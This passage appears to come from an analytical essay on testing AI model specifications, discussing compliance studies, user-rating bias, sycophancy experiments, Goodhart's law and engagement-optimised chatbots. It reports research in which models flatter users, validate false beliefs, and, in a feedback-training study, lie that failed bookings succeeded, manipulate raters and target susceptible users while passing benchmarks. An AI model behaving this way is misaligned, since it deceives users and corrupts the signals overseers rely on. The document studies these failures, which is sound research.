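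Rhodes and Singer also tested the newer GPT-5.5 on the direct and high-pressure prompts. It broke the Model Spec's strict rules, those worded with "must" or similar terms, in 31.7% of tests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models, which Anthropic had no reason to train on OpenAI's document, broke the same rules in 22.0% and 23.2% of tests. These figures probably overstate the problem. The extracted rules often lacked the original qualifications, so some replies may have broken the extracted rule but not the original. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules that they could have tested only by requesting prohibited content, and models tend to obey such rules most reliably.

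Changing the judge moved one model's overall score by as much as 0.22 but barely changed the ranking of the models. A comparison is therefore more useful than an absolute score to a developer investigating a spike in complaints. If complaints rose after an update, the developer can have the same judge score the old and new models on the rule in question. A clear drop would suggest that the new model follows the rule less well, even if the exact scores are unreliable.

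In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three models from different companies judged whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from interpreting the same principles differently.

The test scenarios forced a model to choose between two values, for example when a user asks for a pitch to a company's board that promises guaranteed savings and leaves out every caveat. All five models failed the compliance check in 0.7% of the scenarios where they gave similar answers, and in 9.7% of those where their answers diverged most. If five different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer, and when Zhang and colleagues examined such scenarios, they found principles that were ambiguous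 or contradicted each other. The pattern is a warning sign of a flawed specification, but it doesn't prove one in any single case, because models from one company may also share a fault in their training.

A contradictory or ambiguous rule is hard to place in the Bayesian example, because the model has not clearly disobeyed it and the rule may not prescribe anything harmful. The specification is still at fault, since it leaves the model's behaviour to chance or to whatever training happened to reward.

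### Why did troubling conversations with Claude become more common?

Even a large and careful analysis of deployment data can fail to identify the link at fault. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude for signs of what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will leave users with distorted beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. One example is a user who repeatedly sends a partner messages written entirely by the model.

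Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study longer-term changes, the researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier found that moderate or severe signs of disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though the rate stayed below 10% throughout. Users rated the flagged conversations more favourably than average.

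The increase came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the new models are natural suspects. Sharma and colleagues considered this explanation and several others:

- People may have brought different subjects to Claude. Conversations in high-risk areas such as relationships did become more common, but the rate also rose within those areas, so a change of subject cannot be the whole explanation.
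- Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Signs of vulnerability rose substantially, and people may confide more in a system they have used for a year.
- The people who gave ratings may have changed. If a better model makes fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer mistakes to report, and conversations of other kinds make up a larger share of what remains.

An example shows how the last explanation could work. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 400 involve basic errors and 20 show signs of disempowerment potential. If a new model halves the errors and nothing else changes, users will rate 800 conversations. The same 20 conversations now make up 2.5% of the total instead of 2%. The rate has risen by a quarter, even though the new model makes fewer basic errors and is no worse on disempowerment.

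The timing is only weak evidence about the cause. The rate climbed over several months, whereas a change caused entirely by a new model should have appeared soon after its release. But a new model could also have gradual effects, by attracting different users or changing how existing users behave. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the rise probably had several causes and that they could not attribute it to any one of them.

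Neither Anthropic nor its critics could use this trend to show whether Anthropic's constitution was flawed. Blaming the document would require evidence that a change in the models caused at least part of the rise, and that the models were doing what the document prescribed. The analysis does not establish the first point. It is still useful as a warning because it identified kinds of conversation that deserve closer study, whatever made them more frequent.

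### Testing two models is not testing two specifications

An A/B test avoids much of this confusion. Both groups use the product over the same period, so a change in the public mood or in the mix of users should affect them equally.

Users in an A/B test interact with a model, and its specification is only one of the things that shape its behavior. The candidates for OpenAI's April 2025 update differed in their training recipes, but OpenAI has not suggested that they were meant to follow different rules. The rules were very likely the same for every version, so the test could show which version users preferred but not which rules would serve them better.

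To compare two specifications, a developer would need two documents that differ in a known way, perhaps in a single rule about criticism. It would have to train a model on each, using the same base model, data and settings. Because training is partly random, it should ideally train several models on each document. It would then need to confirm that each model follows its own document, because comparing models that both ignore the rule would reveal nothing about it. Finally, it would have to place the models in identical products, assign users at random, and measure an outcome chosen in advance.

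No company has published a test that meets all these conditions, but researchers have carried out parts of one. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a "Public" constitution with as many distinct ideas as the one Anthropic was then using. They trained one model on each constitution, with the same data, settings and random seeds (starting values for the random parts of training). The model trained on the Public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics.

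The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the experiment compared two specifications, which an ordinary A/B test does not do. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so they could not show that obeying the public's rules made the Public model less biased. They also measured the models' performance on standard tests, not what happened to people who used the models.

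A more recent experiment suggests that even a well-controlled comparison may not give a lasting answer. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions. Three drew on major ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by moral rules; and virtue ethics, which stresses good character. The fourth described an assistant that defers to human authority. A separate model used each constitution to revise answers to the same prompts, and the researchers trained copies of a small language model, Mistral 7B, on the revised answers.

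When the safety examples covered many kinds of harmful request, the virtue-ethics model was the safest, the consequentialist and deontological models were about equal, and the deferential model was the least safe. The researchers then kept the constitutions the same but replaced the varied safety examples with an equal number that dealt only with harassment. When they tested the models on the full range of harmful requests again, the consequentialist model was the safest by a significant margin.

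Del Pinal and colleagues used a model far smaller than commercial ones and only 500 safety examples for each version, so the effect may be weaker in a system with much broader training. Even so, a specification's results may depend on the training that accompanies it. A company that finds one specification better than another has shown this only for its current training method, and would need to repeat the comparison after a major change to that method.

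## Do high user ratings mean that the specified behaviour is good for users?

User ratings are the easiest outcome for companies to collect when comparing two specifications. Suppose a developer ran such a comparison properly and users gave one model many more thumbs-ups than the other. To conclude that that model's specification is better for users, the developer would have to assume that people approve of what is good for them.

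### The case for ratings

It is often reasonable to assume that highly rated behaviour is good for users, because users know their own aims. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter knows whether they want to leave on good terms, and a programmer finds out within minutes whether a suggested fix works, while a researcher reading the transcript has to guess. OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong is consistent with this, since few people have a reason to mark down an answer that helped them.

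Ratings also let the people affected judge what a good answer is, a decision a company would otherwise make for them. Sharma and colleagues, whose study of Claude contains some of the best evidence against trusting ratings, argue that values are personal and that people must discover their own. They think an assistant that replaces the user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it is meant to help. They also don't treat deference as harmful in itself, because adults sometimes hand over a decision willingly. A developer should therefore have good evidence that users need something else before overruling their favourable ratings.

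High user ratings are most reliable as evidence of benefit when users can check the result. Users can often discover faulty code by running it, but someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice can't find out how staying would have gone. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, about 40% concerned software development. Fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

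### Three senses of "good for users"

"Good for users" can mean at least three things, and a rating button records only one of them.

- Momentary approval is the user's verdict during a conversation or just after it.
- Considered approval is the verdict the user would give later, knowing the relevant facts and having seen what came of the advice.
- Welfare is how the user's life goes by some stated standard, such as health, money or friendships, whatever the user thinks of the answer.

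The writer of the fast-food haiku might enjoy pure praise that evening but wish, a month later, that the assistant had mentioned the syllable pattern. Whether either reply made the writer's life go better is a separate question, and for one haiku, probably neither did. Considered approval can also diverge from welfare, as when a person is glad, on reflection, to have heard an unpleasant truth that left them less happy.

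A specification could aim at any of the three. If it aims at considered approval or welfare, a thumbs-up is a surrogate outcome, and its value depends on how well it predicts the intended one. Several studies have measured approval alongside another outcome, so their results can show where the prediction fails.

### How users rated troubling conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues examined thumbs-up rates in the same rated conversations that they used to study trends. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, they compared the percentage of positive ratings in conversations that their classifier had marked as moderate or severe with the baseline percentage for all rated conversations.

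Disempowerment potential is only a risk, so the researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

| What the conversation contained | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any of the three kinds | Above the baseline |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above the baseline |
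| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Well below the baseline |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below the baseline |

Users gave high ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential across subject areas, so generous raters in one area, such as relationship advice, alone don't explain the result. The split in the lower rows is more informative. The classifier often identified unwanted judgements and actions from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message written by Claude, and a user who has just told Claude that its advice was a mistake is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

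Users may rate a conversation highly because they don't realise it left them with a false belief. Sharma and colleagues describe people who came to believe in conspiracies after Claude validated their suspicions. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money, yet most still held the belief when the conversation ended. They thought Claude had helped them see the truth, so a high rating was the natural response.

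The pattern suggests that users mark down only the harm they have noticed by the time they rate. A small calculation with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 70% of all rated conversations receive a thumbs-up, and that in one group of conversations the model misleads every user. Users who haven't noticed give a thumbs-up 80% of the time, because the answer pleased them, and users who have noticed do so 20% of the time. If n is the proportion who notice before rating, the thumbs-up rate for the group is:

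0.8 × (1 − n) + 0.2 × n = 0.8 − 0.6n

When 5% of users notice the error, the rate is 77%, above the baseline. It falls below 70% only when more than a sixth notice, and it is 50% when half notice. The model has misled every user in all three cases. A developer who saw only the ratings would judge these conversations better than average or much worse, depending on how easily users could detect the error.

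Sharma and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their analysis of user ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the troubling part. It is also unknown whether the same users would have rated a more careful reply even higher. Signs of real harm were also rare. In the separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the classifier found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%, and no cases of distorted value judgements. The low rating for that last category may therefore rest on few conversations.

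The researchers regard these rates as lower bounds, because users who regret something a week later seldom return to tell the chatbot. For the same reason, the analysis measured users' approval in the moment well, but captured their judgement on reflection only when regret came soon enough to appear in the same conversation. It captured their welfare only when they mentioned what happened to them afterwards.

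### Does a preference model make the same mistake?

Developers often train a preference model, a separate model that predicts which of several answers people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward signal. They don't usually train directly on thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers, as users seemed to.

To get prompts for which a disempowering answer was a real possibility, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations, each ending with a message that invited such an answer, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim or make a decision. A smaller model, instructed to behave badly, answered each prompt ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 prompts that most often produced disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary answers to each of these, and Opus 4.5 graded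 every answer as disempowering or not.

The test used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that the preference model scores highly, so if that model favoured disempowerment, the proportion of disempowering answers should rise with N. The researchers used a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For comparison, they added two artificial preference models, one that always picked a disempowering answer when one was available and one that always avoided them.

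Selecting answers with the real preference model did not substantially change the proportion that were disempowering. This is a better result than the user ratings suggest, since a model that simply matched users' preferences should have increased that proportion. But a preference model that protected users would have reduced it, and this one sometimes selected a disempowering answer when a better one was available.

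The prompts were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The grader was also noisy. It sometimes classified two answers differently for no visible reason, or because one added a phrase such as "but you know best" to otherwise identical advice. The researchers warn that the true effects may be smaller than the measured ones. The test examined one model's prediction of what people prefer and involved no users. Sharma and colleagues suspect that such predictions mostly reflect momentary approval, because most preference data does.

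### Accuracy and approval

An international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that when people describe in general terms what they want from AI, they mention truthfulness more than any other value. These answers are closer to considered approval than ratings are, because the respondents are not reacting to an assistant that has just disagreed with them. Naveed and Fain, of Duke University, tested how people rate an assistant that does disagree.

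The study tested one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three personas and a baseline that received no persona instructions. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement, push back on errors and hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. These instructions resemble a strict version of OpenAI's rule against sycophancy. The "soft-sycophantic" persona had to affirm the user before raising any concern, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona had to agree even when it had doubts.

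Naveed and Fain first ran the personas through standard tests. In one, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. In another, the model judged the same quarrel twice, once from each side's point of view, and the researchers counted how often it told both parties they were not at fault.

| Persona | Correct answers, neutral questions | Correct answers after repeated pressure | Quarrels in which it cleared both sides |
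|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The personas had about the same knowledge but differed enormously in whether they would stand by it.

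Next, 200 American adults each talked with one of the personas about three contested policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion they rated the assistant on a five-point scale. The objective persona scored lower than the baseline on both mean satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and mean trust (3.73 against 4.26). Participants also found it less respectful than any of the other personas, although its instructions included being respectful.

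The baseline, however, had the highest mean satisfaction, ahead of both personas instructed to flatter, though the differences among these three were not statistically significant. One likely reason that instructions to flatter did not raise satisfaction is that the baseline was already agreeable. On a set of survey questions about language research, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Another may be that a mean of 4.41 out of 5 leaves little room for improvement. This adds to the doubt about why users preferred HH in OpenAI's A/B test.

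Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policies on which reasonable people disagree, so their study does not show that people prefer false answers to correct ones. The objective persona was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and be brief. Participants may have disliked its manner rather than its independence, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two. No persona in the study was instructed to be both candid and warm, as OpenAI's compliant reply to the haiku was.

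A separate group of 198 people used the same personas to get feedback on two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. An automated grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. On average, the emails improved by 0.34 points with the objective persona and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one, but the final scores did not differ detectably after adjustment for the quality of the first drafts. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since nearly two-thirds of the writers described their English as advanced.

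The study therefore measured momentary approval in one group and quality of work in another, but not considered approval or welfare. One result hints at a benefit that users might value only later. Participants were less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. On a question such as the four-day week, some loss of confidence could be a sign of learning. But the overall difference among personas narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and lower confidence isn't always better justified than higher confidence.

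### Flattering advice about real quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, published in Science) provides more direct evidence because it measured approval and judgement in the same people. The paper first surveyed 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that on average they endorsed a user's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

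Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model instructed either to take their side or not to. Participants in all three experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship (for example by apologising) and how good the advice was.

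| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In the live conversations, sycophantic replies made participants an estimated 25% surer that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends than critical replies did, yet participants rated the sycophantic advice 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Neither a warm tone nor who participants thought had written the reply noticeably changed the effect on their judgement. The effects were smaller for real quarrels than for imagined ones, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own lives.

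The published version adds the experiment on authorship to the two reported in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The added experiment also repeats the main result with new participants. This is reassuring, although the same team ran it and reused some of the material.

A developer who required models to be candid about users' own conduct would have received lower ratings in all three experiments, but people would have been more willing to admit fault. It is less certain that users would have been better off, because Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the advice, not whether anyone apologised or whether the relationship recovered. An apology may also benefit the other person more than the user. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, so the critical model may have given bad advice to some participants who had behaved well.

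The experiments therefore measured participants' approval in the moment, along with something that might predict their welfare. Participants were not asked weeks later which kind of advice they were glad to have received.

### Criticism and follow-up experiments

Shaoshuai Meng, of Peking University, challenged part of the study in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026). Meng accepted that the experiments linked affirming replies to changes in people's intentions, but questioned the human responses used for comparison. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not represent ordinary social life, where people also flatter one another, and that less sycophantic models might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

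In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is right, because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor or an assistant. They had used the judgement of strangers with no stake in the quarrel, and they found similar results when paid online workers supplied the judgements. It is still unclear whether a user's friends would have agreed with the models more or less than the strangers did.

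Meng's objection is mostly about how sycophantic the models are, and it largely doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply with each other. The experiments have a more important limitation, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The models either endorsed the user or disapproved, with no neutral version, so the results cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more certain and how much came from criticism making them more contrite. The researchers had found that users often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

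A later project by an overlapping team included a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that in an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than one with the neutral model. This suggests that the harm from flattery may be smaller when measured against neutrality than against criticism, though it doesn't refute the earlier experiments, which measured participants' views on being right and making amends.

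The same project shows what people are approving of. When 500 participants tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging models without labels and chose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In another of the experiments, with 391 people, the sycophantic model scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising the user's strengths, but not detectably higher for practical information. A single thumbs-up merges these qualities, so a developer who wants to know whether advice was useful should ask about usefulness separately. (A three-week experiment in the project looked for slower effects on users' social lives.)

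Informed users might give more trustworthy ratings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model. Some saw a permanent banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these banners added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

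Both warnings lowered participants' trust in the model and their desire to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They had no reliable effect on how strongly participants believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, though the estimates don't rule out a small benefit. Users may therefore rate a model lower because they have become more suspicious of its advice, even if the advice affects them just as much.

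## What happens when ratings or engagement become the target?

Ratings can mislead even a developer who only observes them, and Goodhart's law suggests that they become less reliable once the developer tries to raise them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control the outcome.

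In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind this collapse. Their examples come from teaching, weather measurement and public policy, but each mechanism has a counterpart in chatbots.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A high score is partly merit and partly luck, so a company that picks the highest scorer selects for both. Suppose it tests twenty versions of a chatbot, and chance accounts for half of the variation in their average ratings. A version that scores 6 points above the average is then likely to be only about 3 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental mechanism, because no inexact measure can avoid it. It is also the easiest to handle, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes problems facing agents that are part of the world they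 reason about. A statistician can discount high scores in advance, which corrects the company's expectations, but the company may still launch the lucky version.

A proxy can also work in ordinary conditions and fail in extreme ones. This is called extremal Goodhart. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds beyond its design limits. In ordinary conversations, replies with some encouragement may well serve users better than curt ones, so a company might see encouragement, ratings and benefit rise together. If it then trains a model to be as encouraging as possible, the model will produce replies unlike any the company has studied, and the earlier pattern will be weak evidence about whether those replies help.

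In causal Goodhart, the developer raises the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever links it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising an imperfect reward signal, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length predicts quality. Once a developer rewards length itself, answers get longer without getting better. A cruder case would be a chatbot that asks for a rating only after the user has said thank you, which would raise its average rating without changing its replies.

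Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone else responds to a target in pursuit of their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a product team whose bonuses depend on the number of returning users might favour replies that end with a teaser. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", but did not explain where the phrasing had come from.

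A model can act as an adversary if it learns to manipulate whoever supplies the score. According to the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the models it studied were not powerful enough to do this, though later ones might be.

### How much flattery would ratings select?

A small example shows how an honest, well-run test can choose the worse model. Let s be the degree of flattery in a model's replies, with 0 meaning none. Suppose that the benefit to users, B, and their average rating, R, are:

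B = 2s − s²

R = 3s − s²

In this invented example, a user's rating of a reply equals the reply's benefit to the user plus s, the amount of flattery in it. This means users reward replies that help them and also enjoy being flattered for its own sake.

| Flattery (s) | Benefit (B) | Rating (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

A little flattery does some good here, as it might for a nervous beginner who would otherwise give up. Benefit and rating rise together up to s = 1, so a company that checked its ratings in this range would conclude they were an excellent guide. But if it ran an A/B test between models at s = 1 and s = 1.5, the second would have a higher rating (2.25 rather than 2) and a lower benefit (0.75 rather than 1). A company that chose by rating would pick the worse model, and more participants would only make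 it more confident in that choice. Models at s = 1 and s = 2 would tie on rating, even though the second has no benefit.

The damage depends on how much users enjoy flattery for its own sake. If the rating is B + ks, where k measures that enjoyment, the rating is highest at s = 1 + k/2, where the benefit is 1 − k²/4. With k = 0.2, a company that maximised ratings would lose only 1% of the possible benefit. With k = 1, as in the table, it would lose a quarter, and with k = 2 it would lose all of it. With k = 3, the benefit would be −1.25, and users would be better off with a model that never flattered them. A slight bias in ratings may be tolerable, but the loss grows with the square of the bias.

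El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The flattery example fits the strong form because benefit falls as ratings keep rising. They prove that the form depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. For a chatbot, a very large gap would be a conversation that delights the user but does serious damage, such as one where the chatbot assures a person in a manic episode that they have a divine mission.

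### Training, launching and rewriting

Pressure to raise ratings can affect a model at three points. The most direct is training, when a developer uses ratings as a reward signal, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in April 2025.

A developer can keep ratings out of training and still use them to decide which model to launch. Suppose engineers produce candidates at s = 0.8, 1 and 1.3 for reasons unrelated to ratings. The candidate at s = 1.3 has the highest rating (2.21, compared with 2 at s = 1), so the developer launches it. The next candidates are variations on that model, and the developer again launches the highest-rated one. After several rounds of this selection, the launched model settles near s = 1.5.

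The same pressure can also change the specification. Suppose it calls for s = 1 and the company's models comply. The company tries a new wording that allows s = 1.5, sees ratings rise, and adopts it. A model at 1.5 then passes the conformance tests, while the model that would serve users best fails them. This is arguably the worst of the three outcomes, because staff no longer have a standard for recognising the flattery as a fault.

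Specifications have some protection that training runs lack. OpenAI lets any employee comment on its Model Spec or propose changes, requires approval by a broad group from across the company, and publishes the result. A rule that openly told the model to flatter users would have to get through that process, but a habit of choosing whichever wording tests best would be harder to notice, because each revision could look reasonable by itself.

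### What models learned from simulated users in 2024

Some months before the April 2025 update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how badly training on user feedback could go (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model towards those with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

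| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant short-term experience after taking the action | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
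| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user gave exploitable ratings. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from background information about their character. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and treated everyone else properly.

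Such a pattern would be hard to see in an average. If 2% of users went from giving a thumbs-up 40% of the time to giving one 90% of the time, and nobody else changed, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point, which the company would record as a modest improvement. Nobody knows what share of users is exploitable in this way, but 2% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 is 10 million.

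Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, even up to 75% of it, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

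Williams and colleagues also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is close to what *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had described as a future possibility, because the model was influencing the people who rated it. This does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone. When the researchers let the therapy model reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

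The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but it doesn't measure how often commercial training produces such results. The users were simulated, the models were small even for 2024 (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and the researchers call the setting on risky actions unrealistic. Their argument assumes only that at least a small minority of real people will reward replies that harm them.

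HH, OpenAI's update the following spring, had real users, and it failed more visibly because it flattered nearly everyone. A model that flattered only the most susceptible might have provoked no outcry. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gives no details of either. OpenAI was still correcting flattery the next year. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, lists an update of 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6 less flattering for people on free and low-cost plans.

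### Fifteen versions of an engaging chatbot

Meta has published a much fuller account of what happens when a company deliberately pursues engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025. It tested the first seven mainly with its own staff and contractors, opened the product to the public in July 2024, and then released eight more.

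Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, usually giving the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%. It measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which a person used the product. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it.

Engagement can't serve directly as a training score, because it can be measured only after many people have used a finished model. Meta therefore used reward models, mostly preference models trained on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. Before each release, it also calculated a win rate, the percentage of cases in which a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. It calculated separate win rates for conversations from real users and from internal testers.

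| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, real users | Win rate, internal testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

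On each measure, seven of the eight versions had a positive estimate, and five of those gains were statistically significant. Six versions were positive on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, for version 14, and 19.4% in depth, for version 13. Some of the gains had little to do with conversation. Nie and colleagues credit image generation with a 1.7% gain in breadth for version 9, and say it was the main driver of engagement in version 10, when the model began to send pictures unprompted.

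By the reward model's estimate for real users, Version 12 was the best release yet, with a win rate of 70.7%, but its win rate on internal conversations dropped to 43.7% and depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model overrated because its training data contained few like them, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. Meta then capped win rates at 65% and treated a large gap between the two rates as a warning.

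There is little evidence for the 65% ceiling. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected it, but they report a win rate of 68.1% with real users for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, which also did well, exceeded 65% too. The gap between the rates fits the results better. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version, although a single failure is not enough to establish a rule.

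Meta also tried to predict users' own signals, such as a thumbs-up or whether a person continued the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these predictions unsafe as a direct target for reinforcement learning:

- Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions that would have helped.
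- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to OpenAI's sycophancy problem.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
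- The predictor gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the reply it was supposed to judge.

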